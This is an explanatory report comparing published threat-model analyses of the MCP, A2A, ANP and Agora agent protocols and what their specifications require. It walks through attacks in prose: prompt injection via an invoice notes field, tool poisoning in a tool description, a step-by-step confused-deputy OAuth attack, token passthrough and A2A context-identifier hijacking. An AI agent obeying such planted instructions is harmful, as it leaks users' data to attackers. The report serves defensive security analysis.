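# Published threat-model analyses of MCP, A2A and other agent protocols

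## How agent protocols work and what a threat model asks of them

An agent protocol is a set of rules for the messages that AI agents exchange with tools, data sources and other agents. In this report, an AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step toward a goal and ordinary software carries it out, for example by querying a database or editing a file. Without a common protocol, developers need a separate connector for every pairing of an application with a tool, so ten applications and twenty tools need up to 200 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of 30 implementations.

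Security researchers focus mostly on two protocols. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another, often one run by a different company. Both companies have since given up ownership. The protocols are now part of the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that A2A joined in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) puts monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs, the code libraries that developers build on) at more than 97 million. More than 150 organizations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

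MCP's revisions are dated 2024-11-05, 2025-03-26, 2025-06-18, 2025-11-25 and 2026-07-28, and A2A reached version 1.0 on March 12, 2026. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), two of MCP's lead maintainers, plan the next revision for March 30, 2027. Readers of a security analysis need to check which version it covers. For example, Zheng and Zhang fault MCP for not revoking credentials when a session closes, but MCP has had no protocol-level sessions since July 2026, so that criticism needs restating for the current version.

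### One request through MCP

MCP defines three roles. The host is the application the user runs, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. A client is a component inside the host that holds one connection to one server. The server is the program that offers tools or data over that connection, and it can run on the user's machine or someone else's. The host has most of the responsibility. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it controls which connections exist, handles the user's consent and gathers what comes back from all the clients.

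Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant which invoices are overdue, and the company keeps its invoices in a database behind an MCP server. The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request, and the server has returned an entry for each tool, containing a name (such as `find_invoices`), usually a plain-language description, and a schema that defines the inputs. The host adds these entries to the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. The model uses the question and the entries to select `find_invoices`. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs, and the server runs the query and returns the matching rows. The host adds this result to the context, and the model then either answers the bookkeeper or selects another tool.

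The Model Context Protocol's tools page describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can invoke them on its own, although the page recommends that a person be able to refuse any call. Servers can also offer resources, which are read-only data such as files or records, and prompts, which are reusable templates for a request.

Sampling is the MCP feature that lets a server ask the client's language model to generate text from a prompt. If the invoice server needs a long dispute summarized during a call, it returns a message requesting input. The client passes this to the host, the host gets the summary from its own model, and the client repeats the original request with the summary attached. The server can thus use a model it can't access directly, and it also writes that model's prompt. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the release candidate for the July 2026 revision proposed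 deprecating sampling and having servers call model providers directly. Under MCP's versioning rules, deprecated features ordinarily stay in the protocol for at least twelve months.

A stated design principle of MCP is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The invoice server, for example, receives a query about overdue invoices but not the bookkeeper's earlier discussion. This separation limits what servers receive but does much less about what they send, because descriptions and results from every connected server can end up in one context, where the model processes them together. A hostile server can therefore still try to influence a model that has access to another server's data, even if it cannot read that data itself.

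### One task through A2A

In A2A, a client agent sends tasks to a remote agent that has its own model and tools. The remote agent doesn't show how it carries out the tasks, a principle the protocol's designers call opaque execution. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent could use an outside firm's agent to run a compliance check on a new supplier.

The purchasing agent first fetches the firm's Agent Card, a structured text file usually kept at a fixed address on the firm's website. The card gives the remote agent's identity, skills, network addresses and login requirements. The firm writes the card itself and may add a cryptographic signature. A signature can show who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent has the listed skills. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the card as the only trust anchor for everything that follows.

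The login comes next and normally involves an access token, a string of characters that a login service issues and a program presents with each request to show what it may do. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for obtaining one. When a user wants an assistant to read a calendar, the assistant sends the user to the calendar provider's own login page, the user approves read access, and the provider issues a token that allows reading, usually for a limited time. The assistant never handles the password. Many such tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or the provider cancels it. MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025. In A2A, the Agent Card lists the accepted login methods, and the client agent obtains its token elsewhere and sends it in a message header. An early version of the A2A Protocol specification put obtaining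 credentials outside the protocol's scope.

After logging in, the purchasing agent sends its request in a message. The remote agent can answer a trivial request with a single message. A compliance check takes longer, so the remote agent opens a task and assigns it a task identifier. A context identifier groups related tasks and messages, so the manufacturer can ask about the same supplier next week without starting over. The task moves through a fixed set of states, which Ghumare (2026) lays out for developers in *A2A v1.0*. It starts as submitted, then becomes working. If the remote agent lacks a document or needs a further login, the task enters an interrupted state until the client agent responds. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and a completed check produces an artifact, here the compliance report.

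The remote agent may also delegate work. The compliance firm's agent might pass a sanctions search to a third company's agent, which might pass part of it to a fourth. Each agent logs in only to the next one, so the sanctions agent receives the compliance firm's credentials and has no built-in way to verify that the request began with the manufacturer. Engineers at the data company Eon ran into this problem when they moved parts of an in-house assistant behind A2A. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, but that they would still choose A2A again.

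Lotfi and colleagues base the contrast with MCP on trust, describing MCP servers as subordinate tool providers under full host control and remote agents as opaque peers. This somewhat overstates the host's power, because a host decides whether to connect to a remote MCP server and what to send it, but doesn't control the code that runs there. The two protocols are also used together in practice, since a remote agent will often call MCP servers to do its work, and the client agent can't see those calls.

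### Other agent protocols

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora also recur in the literature. ANP is designed for open networks where agents find and authenticate one another through decentralized identifiers, without a central login service. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) count ANP among the four most mature agent protocols. Zheng and Zhang, who expand the initials as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", treat it as a white paper and the least mature of the five protocols they examined. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats and share them as written "protocol documents". Its design assumes that the agents cooperate, and Anbiaee and colleagues found no explicit threat model in it.

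The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) came from IBM and merged into A2A in August 2025. Zheng and Zhang's 2026 paper still covers it as a separate, evolving standard. The Agent Client Protocol, a different protocol with the same initials, connects code editors such as Zed and the JetBrains products to coding agents and lets those agents read and write files directly.

### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

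Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. In the invoice example, a supplier could write in an invoice's notes field that the assistant should report the invoice as paid. The server returns the note as part of an ordinary result, and the host adds it to the context. The context's format doesn't reliably separate the bookkeeper's request from the supplier's note, so the model may act on both.

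Older injection attacks, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, exploit a program that parses its input by fixed rules, and developers can prevent them by handling the input correctly. A language model responds to text probabilistically, so the same planted sentence may fail nine times and work the tenth. Later experiments therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

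Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. For example, the bookkeeper might also install a currency converter whose description ends with an instruction to fetch all invoices first and include them in the conversion request. The description enters the model's context as soon as the host lists the tool, so the instruction can affect the model before anyone uses the converter. It could also steer calls to the invoice server, even though that server is working as its developers intended.

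### What a threat model contains

A threat model specifies what is to be protected, who might attack it, what the attacker can do, and which parts are trusted. For the bookkeeper, the invoices might be what needs protection. The attacker might be a supplier who can write in the notes field but has no login, and the host, servers and network might be trusted. Under these assumptions, the planted note is a threat but the poisoned currency converter is not, because every server is trusted. Without that assumption, tool poisoning would also be in scope.

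Published analyses assume different attackers. Zheng and Zhang start from the Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the network and can intercept, alter, replay and insert messages. They add three abilities specific to agents: injecting prompts, exaggerating the capabilities that a tool or agent advertises, and passing on more authority than anyone granted. Lotfi and colleagues assume an attacker who has logged in properly, knows the A2A specification thoroughly and sends only messages that conform to it. This attacker may be a client agent, a remote agent or an intermediary between them. Their analysis excludes transport security and specific software products. Because of such differences, two studies of the same protocol can list different threats and both be correct.

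Many analysts use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat categories that Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s, to avoid overlooking whole classes of attack.

| Category | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An attacker's server passes for the company's invoice server |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters a bank account number in a result |
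| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | An employee denies approving a payment, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | The server returns another department's invoices |
| Denial of service | Making a service unusable | A flood of queries ties up the database |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | A user with read access gets the server to delete records |

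Prompt injection does not fit neatly into any of the six STRIDE categories. The supplier's note tampers with what the model treats as its instructions, but the result may be information disclosure or elevation of privilege, depending on what those instructions are. Two analysts can put the same attack in different categories, so counts per category are hard to compare across papers.

### Whose flaw it is

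Protocol specifications use capitalized keywords to show how binding each instruction is, following RFC 2119, a convention for internet standards. MUST marks a requirement, and MAY marks an option. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences. According to MCP's tools page, servers MUST sanitize tool outputs, and clients SHOULD validate tool results before passing them to the model. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP's reference SDK did neither. Only the missing sanitization violates the specification, because validation is a recommendation.

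One incident can show the three places where a fault may lie. The compliance firm's remote agent serves many clients, and a rival of the manufacturer obtains the confidential supplier file.

It may have been an implementation flaw, a weakness caused by code that violates the specification or ordinary secure-coding practice. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that A2A 1.0 requires an authorization check on every operation. If the firm's developers forgot the check on task retrieval, any logged-in client that supplies the manufacturer's task identifier receives the file, and the developers have to add the check.

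The fault may instead be a deployment error, in which the firm ran sound code with the wrong settings. A sample server in Ghumare's guide uses an option called `noAuthentication`, which is harmless in a demonstration on a developer's own machine. An operator who puts the same configuration on the public internet cannot tell the rival from the manufacturer, and the remedy is to turn authentication on.

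The last possibility is a specification flaw, a weakness that remains when every party follows the specification. Lotfi and colleagues argue that A2A has one because its specification doesn't tie a context identifier to the client that owns it. The rival logs in under its own name and submits a new task with the manufacturer's context identifier. The remote agent treats the task as part of the existing conversation and uses the manufacturer's material to answer it. If they are right, every faithful implementation has this weakness, and only A2A's maintainers can remove it for everyone. Lotfi and colleagues reported the finding to the maintainers, and the project's steering committee has responded.

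AGNTCY's account suggests a different verdict on the same incident. If the specification already requires every operation to stay within the caller's boundaries, a server that accepts a stranger's context identifier has violated it, and the developers are at fault. Zheng and Zhang use a separate label, "Ambiguity-Fail", for cases where the documents do not settle what behavior is correct.

The number of specification flaws researchers find also depends on how they define compliance. Lotfi and colleagues assume that a compliant party meets every MUST and every SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. They list only the weaknesses that remain under those conditions. Researchers who required only the MUST clauses would find more flaws in the same text. Zheng and Zhang instead classify a broken MUST as a failure to conform and a neglected SHOULD as a "hardening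 gap". Where the text has no rule, as with limits on how much authority an A2A agent may pass along, they call the omission a design gap and suggest sending the maintainers a feature request.

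## What the specifications say about their own risks

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles "at the protocol level" and asks developers to build the consent screens and access controls themselves. The overview page of the November 2025 revision lists four principles. Users must understand and consent to every data access and operation. Hosts must get consent before they expose a user's data to a server. Hosts must also get consent before invoking any tool, since a tool can amount to arbitrary code execution. Users must approve every sampling request.

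### Why the maintainers leave tool safety to the host

A protocol can specify the format of a message, but it can't control what a language model does after reading it. For example, a note that a supplier plants in a bookkeeper's invoice data is a valid tool result, and any format rule that excluded it would also exclude honest notes.

The maintainers develop this argument most fully in a March 2026 blog post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Annotations are optional labels in which a server describes how a tool behaves: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A client should assume the worst about an unlabeled tool. But a hostile server can apply the read-only label to a tool that deletes files. When the idea was first reviewed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a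 client could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and require clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers.

Even accurate labels would leave a second problem, because a tool's risk depends on what else is connected. A tool that searches email does little harm alone, but it becomes dangerous in a session that also exposes the model to a stranger's text and lets it send data out, a combination the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Servers can't detect this combination because MCP deliberately hides them from one another. The host can, so the maintainers want it to require stricter approvals once untrusted text has entered a session. For firm guarantees, they point to network controls and sandboxes, which let a program reach only what its operator allows.

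This is a strong argument about enforcement, but it doesn't settle how much the specification should require of hosts. MCP already requires servers to check whom a token was issued for, even though no message format can make them do it. The maintainers' account also suggests that many hosts do little with the responsibility. As of March 2026, most clients treated installing a server as enough evidence of trust, and none showed annotations in their approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in wide use was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

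### What MCP requires for tools and sampling

In the MCP specification, keywords such as "must" are binding only in capitals, and the four principles use a lower-case "must". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses capitals, but says only that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call. A host that never asks for approval therefore departs from a principle and a recommendation without breaking a requirement.

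The requirements are stricter for servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize what they return. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, validate results before the model reads them, set time limits and keep logs. The only relevant requirement for clients is that they MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

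This division works well when an honest server passes on a stranger's text, but less well when the server is hostile, because its author has no reason to sanitize anything. The useful safeguards are then the client's, and most of those are recommendations. For example, the poisoned currency converter carries its instruction in the `description` field, which the tool format keeps separate from `annotations`. The overview page advises distrusting "descriptions of tool behavior" more broadly, but with a lower-case "should". A host could probably put the converter's description straight into the model's context and still comply with every MUST. If the host followed the recommendation to show inputs, the bookkeeper might notice that a currency request contained invoices.

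One likely reason for the softer wording is that MCP's users want different things. The maintainers describe a split between companies that want more annotations and developers of autonomous agents, who find confirmation prompts a nuisance and rely on sandboxes. If the specification required these prompts, every unattended agent would violate it.

In the July 2026 draft of Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, clients SHOULD let users approve each sampling request, edit the prompt and review the answer before the server gets it, and SHOULD limit the rate of requests. Both sides MUST "handle sensitive data appropriately", which is too vague to test. The host may change or ignore the system prompt that a server supplies, and may withhold context that the server asked for. The released July revision deprecates sampling, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*. A draft of Model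 Context Protocol's new overview drops the sampling principle but keeps the sentence about what the protocol cannot enforce.

### The Security Best Practices document

MCP's most detailed account of its own risks is a separate guidance document. It first appeared with the June 2025 revision, according to that revision's changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). A copy of the original text, Glama's *Security Best Practices*, covers three attacks: the confused deputy, token passthrough and session hijacking.

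Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), the version filed under November 2025, adds five more: server-side request forgery, compromise through local servers, malicious login addresses, command execution through local proxies, and overly broad permissions. Some of these may have been added after November, since the changelog for that revision, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), records only that the guidance changed. Model Context Protocol's current document replaces session hijacking with an attack on state handles and adds mix-up attacks and impersonation through localhost, for a total of ten.

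None of the ten entries covers tool poisoning. The 2025 versions described prompt injection through a stolen session, but that entry disappeared when MCP dropped sessions. Most of the document concerns logins and tokens, where a precise rule can fix a vulnerability. Those rules have limited reach because authorization is optional in MCP. Under the November 2025 MCP specification, servers reached over HTTP SHOULD follow the authorization rules, while local servers that communicate through standard input and output (the "stdio" transport) SHOULD NOT and instead take their credentials from the local environment.

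### The confused-deputy attack

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. In MCP, the deputy is a proxy server that connects MCP clients to an outside service.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant reaches an online accounting service through such a proxy. Four conditions make the attack possible:

- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the accounting service, whichever assistant is behind the request. A client identifier is the name under which a login service knows an application.
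- The proxy lets new MCP clients register automatically, a feature called dynamic client registration. Each new client gets its own identifier with the proxy and supplies a redirect address, where the proxy will send the user's browser after login.
- The accounting service stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, so that it needn't ask again.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client.

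The attack then runs as follows:

1. The bookkeeper connects the assistant in the normal way. The accounting service asks whether to allow the proxy, the bookkeeper agrees, and the service sets its cookie.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own website.
3. The attacker sends the bookkeeper a link that starts a login for this new client.
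4. The bookkeeper clicks. The browser arrives at the accounting service with the proxy's usual identifier and the old cookie, so the service skips its consent screen.
5. The accounting service sends the proxy an authorization code, a short-lived string that an application exchanges for an access token. The proxy makes the exchange and then creates an authorization code of its own for the new client.
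6. The proxy sends its code to the redirect address on file, which belongs to the attacker.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for an MCP access token and can now use the accounting service through the proxy as the bookkeeper.

The attacker doesn't need the bookkeeper's password or cookie. The accounting service recognizes an application that the bookkeeper approved, but it can't detect that a different client is now using it. MCP also requires PKCE, which checks that only the program that began a login can redeem the resulting code. PKCE doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker's client began the login.

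The countermeasure is a second consent screen, which the proxy itself shows before forwarding a user to the accounting service. The June 2025 guidance required this in one sentence, and later versions explain how to build it. The proxy MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before forwarding each login. The screen MUST show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect address. The proxy MUST also reject any redirect address that does not exactly match the registered one.

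The proxy attaches a random, single-use value to each login and checks it when the browser returns. It MUST NOT store that value in the browser until the user has approved the client, because otherwise an attacker could craft a link that bypasses the consent screen.

With these measures, the bookkeeper would see a request from an unfamiliar client with an unfamiliar address, but might still approve it, particularly if the attacker had registered the client under a familiar name. The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. The guidance now requires per-client consent, so a proxy that omits it has what this report calls an implementation flaw.

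### Token passthrough

Token passthrough occurs when an MCP server accepts a token that a login service issued for another service and forwards it there. For example, the bookkeeper's assistant might hold a token for the accounting service and give it to an MCP server, which attaches it to its own requests to the accounting service. Developers may find this convenient because the server needs no login arrangements of its own.

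MCP forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it to that service. Someone who steals such a token can also use it at the server, and can use the server to take data out. The server may be unable to read a token that another company issued, so it can't reliably tell its clients apart. The receiving service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes incidents harder to investigate. Rate limits and monitoring can also fail if they depend on knowing which service a token was issued for.

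The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that a server MUST reject any token not meant for it and MUST NOT pass on a token it received from a client. A server that needs to call another service obtains a separate token as a client of that service. MCP clients MUST name the intended server whenever they request a token. If the login service supports the feature, it can then write that name into the token.

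### Other attacks in MCP's guidance

Several entries concern a hostile server that attacks the client during login. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets another machine to fetch an address the attacker can't reach directly. An MCP client looks up login details at addresses the server supplies. If the client runs in a cloud data center, the server can supply the internal address where cloud machines collect their own credentials, and the client may leak the response in an error message. Clients running on servers MUST consider this risk and take appropriate measures, but the specific measures, such as blocking private network addresses, are only recommended (SHOULD). The current document also covers the reverse case, in which a malicious client gets a login service to fetch an internal address.

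A server can also attack a client through the login page address it supplies. The address might begin with `javascript:`, which can run code inside a client that doesn't check it, or contain text that the operating system's command line executes. The document says clients MUST accept only web addresses and MUST NOT open them through the command line. The damage is greater where a separate proxy on the user's machine starts local servers, because code running inside the client can steal the proxy's token and have the proxy run any command. The document recommends sandboxing, logging and extra authorization for the proxy.

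Local servers carry a simpler danger, since installing one means running someone else's program. One example in the guidance is a startup command that installs a package and also uploads the user's private login key to an attacker. A client that offers one-click installation MUST show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval, whereas a consent prompt before a tool call is only recommended. Running the server in a sandbox is also only a SHOULD.

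The entry on state handles replaced the one on session hijacking. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client an identifier, called a state handle, to send back. An attacker who guesses or obtains the identifier could open another user's cart. Servers with authorization MUST NOT accept the identifier as proof of identity, and they SHOULD tie it to the user who created it. Lotfi and colleagues criticize A2A's context identifiers for much the same weakness.

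Mix-up attacks target clients that deal with many login services. An attacker who controls one of these services tries to make the client hand over a code that an honest service issued. To defend against this, the client must record which service it contacted and compare that with the identity in the response. The maintainers acknowledge that this gives no protection if the honest service omits its identity.

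Localhost impersonation affects applications that run on the user's computer and receive login codes at a local address. Another program on the same computer can pose as a well-known application and collect the code instead. Login services MUST display the redirect address and SHOULD add a warning when it is local. Users can't identify the impostor from the address alone, because the genuine application also uses a local one.

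The last entry concerns overly broad permissions. An attacker can do far more damage with a stolen token that covers every file and database than with one that can only list tools, so the document advises starting with few permissions and adding more when an operation needs them. It also tells clients to request every permission a server publishes if the server doesn't specify which ones are required. The advice therefore depends on servers publishing short lists, and the document lists publishing every permission as a common mistake.

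### What A2A 1.0 requires

The A2A specification treats a remote agent as an ordinary business web service and relies on the security methods that companies already use. A caller's identity travels in the transport layer (the encrypted connection and its message headers) rather than in A2A's own messages. Production systems MUST encrypt their connections, and a remote agent MUST authenticate every request by a method that its Agent Card lists. Companies can therefore reuse their existing login systems, but Eon's engineers found that the caller's identity isn't passed on beyond each hop.

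Signing an Agent Card is optional (MAY). A client that fetches an unsigned card over an encrypted connection knows which website served it, but can't tell whether someone altered the card on that site.

A2A's authorization rules are stricter. Besides checking every operation, a remote agent MUST limit results to what the caller may see, even when a client asks for a list of tasks without naming a context. Each agent's operator chooses the boundary for access, such as a single user, a team or a whole company. This discretion is part of the later dispute over whether A2A's text has a gap.

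Version 1.0 still leaves clients to obtain their credentials outside the protocol, even when a task pauses for a further login.

A webhook is an address the client supplies for the remote agent to report progress on a long task. A malicious client could supply an address inside the agent's private network, so agents SHOULD reject such addresses. A third party could also send the client false progress reports. To prevent this, the agent MUST include the credentials the client specified for the webhook, and the client MUST check them.

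The A2A specification has no dedicated rule against prompt injection. A notice accompanying the project's sample code does warn about it, and advises developers to treat another agent's card, messages and artifacts as untrusted input. An attacker could write an instruction into a card's skill description, and a client that copied the description into a prompt would pass the instruction to its model.

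### ANP and Agora

ANP focuses on identity. Each agent holds a private key and publishes the matching public key in an identity document, so other agents can check who signed a request. The identity method also lets an owner reserve certain keys for actions that need a person's approval. An agent with a valid signature can still send a harmful request.

Agora identifies each protocol document by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text, so an agent can detect changes to the document. Agora is designed for agents that cooperate, so it offers no defense against one that negotiates in bad faith.

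### Acknowledged threats by protocol

In the table, "advice" means guidance without a binding keyword.

| Protocol | Acknowledged threat | Response | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tool calls that the user doesn't want | A person can refuse any call | SHOULD |
| MCP | False tool annotations | Clients distrust them unless the server is trusted | MUST |
| MCP | Harmful text in tool results | Servers sanitize; clients validate | MUST for servers, SHOULD for clients |
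| MCP | Misuse of sampling | User approval and rate limits | SHOULD (feature deprecated) |
| MCP | Confused deputy | The proxy gets consent for each client | MUST |
| MCP | Token passthrough | Servers reject tokens meant for others | MUST |
| MCP | Server-side request forgery | Clients on servers address the risk; they block private addresses | MUST in general, SHOULD for specific measures |
| MCP | Stolen or guessed state handles | A handle doesn't prove identity; servers tie it to a user | MUST for the first, SHOULD for the second |
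| MCP | Malicious local servers | Full command shown and approved; sandbox | MUST for one-click approval, SHOULD for the sandbox |
| MCP | Malicious login addresses | Clients accept only web addresses | MUST |
| MCP | Command execution through a local proxy | Sandboxing and logging | SHOULD |
| MCP | Mix-up between login services | Clients check which service responded | MUST |
| MCP | Impersonation through localhost | Login services show the address and add a warning | MUST for the address, SHOULD for the warning |
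| MCP | Overly broad permissions | Start with few and add more as needed | Advice |
| A2A | Eavesdropping | Encrypted connections in production | MUST |
| A2A | Unidentified callers | Authentication of every request | MUST |
| A2A | Forged or altered Agent Cards | Signed cards | MAY |
| A2A | Access to another client's tasks | Authorization check on every operation | MUST |
| A2A | False webhook notifications | Agents send credentials; clients check them | MUST |
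| A2A | Webhooks aimed at private networks | Agents reject private addresses | SHOULD |
| A2A | Prompt injection from another agent | Treat its data as untrusted | Advice, with the sample code |
| ANP | Impersonation | Signatures tied to decentralized identifiers | Part of the design |
| Agora | Altered protocol documents | Identification by hash | Part of the design |

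## Outside researchers' threat catalogues and where they agree

The MCP maintainers' guidance covers ten attacks, mostly on logins and tokens. Outside researchers have published much longer catalogues, some with around fifty entries. These researchers assume that an attack can enter at any stage of a server's life and through any component, and that nobody controls all the components. The bookkeeper's host, model and invoice server may come from three companies, and the currency converter from a stranger who posted it in a public registry. The researchers therefore see the first job as listing the threats and assigning each one to somebody who can act on it.

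### How the researchers built their lists

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a server's life cycle into creation, operation and update. During creation, a developer registers the server under a name, users install it, and someone should verify its code. During operation, the server runs tools and handles slash commands, the typed shortcuts that some applications offer. During the update phase, its operator rechecks permissions and retires old versions. Examining each phase reveals threats that aren't visible in the message format, such as a fake installer that puts an attacker's program on a user's computer.

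Anbiaee and colleagues apply the same phases to MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. They define four risks for each phase, twelve in all, and word each one as a missing or weak safeguard. In the update phase, for example, a protocol might not require operators to revoke old credentials, or might let an attacker restore a vulnerable version. This wording lets them assess four very different protocols against the same twelve risks. They also test one of the risks, a tool call that goes to the wrong server, in an experiment with MCP.

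Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, divide an A2A system into layers. They use MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a threat-modeling framework for AI agents. Its seven layers are:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, including storage and processing
3. Agent frameworks, including protocols such as A2A
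4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and monitoring
6. Security and compliance controls
7. The ecosystem in which agents interact

An attacker could register a web address one letter away from the compliance firm's and publish a forged Agent Card there. A purchasing agent that finds the card may send the confidential supplier file to the attacker. Habler and colleagues assign this threat to both layer 3, where the client decides to trust the card, and layer 4, which includes the machines that serve it. Because MAESTRO covers the whole application, a list built with it includes both weaknesses that A2A's maintainers could fix and weaknesses that they couldn't. Habler and one of those colleagues, Narajala, also applied MAESTRO to MCP in *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025).

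*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the STRIDE checklist to each component of the system. It lists 57 threats to the host and client, the model, the server, the data stores and tools, and the login server. Of these, 38 fall under tampering or information disclosure, and only one, weak audit logs, falls under repudiation. Some of the threats, such as poisoned training data and model theft, exist without any agent protocol. The paper's main addition is a severity score for every threat.

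In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) divided MCP into four surfaces (user interaction, client, protocol and server) and asked what an attacker could do at each. They compared the resulting threats with existing frameworks and papers, merging those with the same cause and splitting those that need different countermeasures. They then kept only the threats for which they found a documented attack, in a laboratory or in real use. They sorted the remaining 38 into five groups by type of countermeasure, so that a security team can see which threats one fix might address.

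The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is an industry catalogue of 34 threats. The coalition is a project of the standards body OASIS, and the paper's contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google and IBM. The paper sorts the threats into twelve categories and also into three tiers. Seven are specific to MCP's design, eight are familiar threats that take a different form in MCP, and 19 are conventional threats that would apply to almost any networked software.

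The coalition also shows how the threats depend on where a server runs. A server on the bookkeeper's own computer inherits that computer's weaknesses, while a cloud server used by many companies could leak one company's invoices to another.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and adds failures that need no attacker, such as a model misunderstanding a tool and deleting the wrong invoices. It calls these safety hazards. A poisoned tool description counts as a security threat, a term the paper reserves for unauthorized access or changes. The paper also describes how read access can lead to writes, because a model with read-only access to a document may pick up an instruction there and use another tool to carry it out.

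Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, collected 49 attacks from published papers and sorted them by who should stop them. Each attack has a primary defense layer, the earliest point at which someone has enough information and authority to block it. A secondary layer limits the damage if that defense fails. Their example is a rug pull, in which a tool behaves well until users have approved it and then turns malicious. A registry can inspect the tool before listing it, but there may be nothing wrong with it yet. The host is better placed to notice when the tool's behavior changes.

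Rostamzadeh and colleagues list the host as the primary layer for 13 attacks and the client for 11, together almost half of the total. This fits the MCP maintainers' view that the host has most of the responsibility. The model provider is the primary layer for nine attacks, the server and the registry for six each, and the network transport for four.

They also judged which attacks each of 13 defense products could address, based on the products' designs rather than tests. They conclude that the transport layer is almost undefended and name only one product that covers any of it, but their table lists three. The table's percentages also rest on small numbers. There are only four transport attacks, so a product that addresses one scores 25%.

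### Which versions the catalogues describe

Habler and colleagues published their analysis in April 2025, the month Google released A2A. One of the threats they list is task replay, in which an attacker captures a valid request and resends it so that the remote agent does the work twice. In the version they studied, the client chose the task identifier, but in version 1.0 the remote agent assigns it, so this threat needs to be rechecked against the current specification.

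Among the MCP catalogues, the Coalition for Secure AI is the most exact about versions, naming the June and November 2025 revisions. The others vary:

- Hou and colleagues wrote their preprint in spring 2025. It describes sampling as a way to gather data on tool usage and performance, which isn't what the feature does.
- Gaire and colleagues, in December 2025, contrast MCP with web services that authenticate callers through message headers. MCP had adopted OAuth nine months earlier.
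- Shen and colleagues, in March 2026, cite the original specification of November 2024. They describe a remote transport that, according to the coalition, MCP had deprecated by June 2025.
- Huang and colleagues and Rostamzadeh and colleagues refer to the specification without tying their entries to a dated revision.
- Anbiaee and colleagues give the version as "v1.25.0", which matches none of MCP's dated revisions and may be the number of an SDK release.

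None of these catalogues covers the July 2026 revision, which removed protocol-level sessions. Shen and colleagues' entry on session hijacking and Huang and colleagues' entry on missing session controls therefore no longer apply as written. The underlying danger still exists where a server uses state handles.

### One attack under several names

The poisoned currency converter, with its planted instruction to fetch the bookkeeper's invoices, shows why the catalogues' totals are hard to compare.

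The Coalition for Secure AI calls this attack tool poisoning. It separately lists full schema poisoning, which targets the formal definition of a tool's inputs and outputs. For example, the converter's author might add a hidden input or set a malicious default value.

Shen and colleagues call the same attack "tool description poisoning". They also list "full schema poisoning", but use the term for instructions hidden in the descriptions of individual inputs. A third entry, "preference manipulation", covers metadata that makes the model favor one tool over competing ones, such as a claim that every accountant should use a particular converter.

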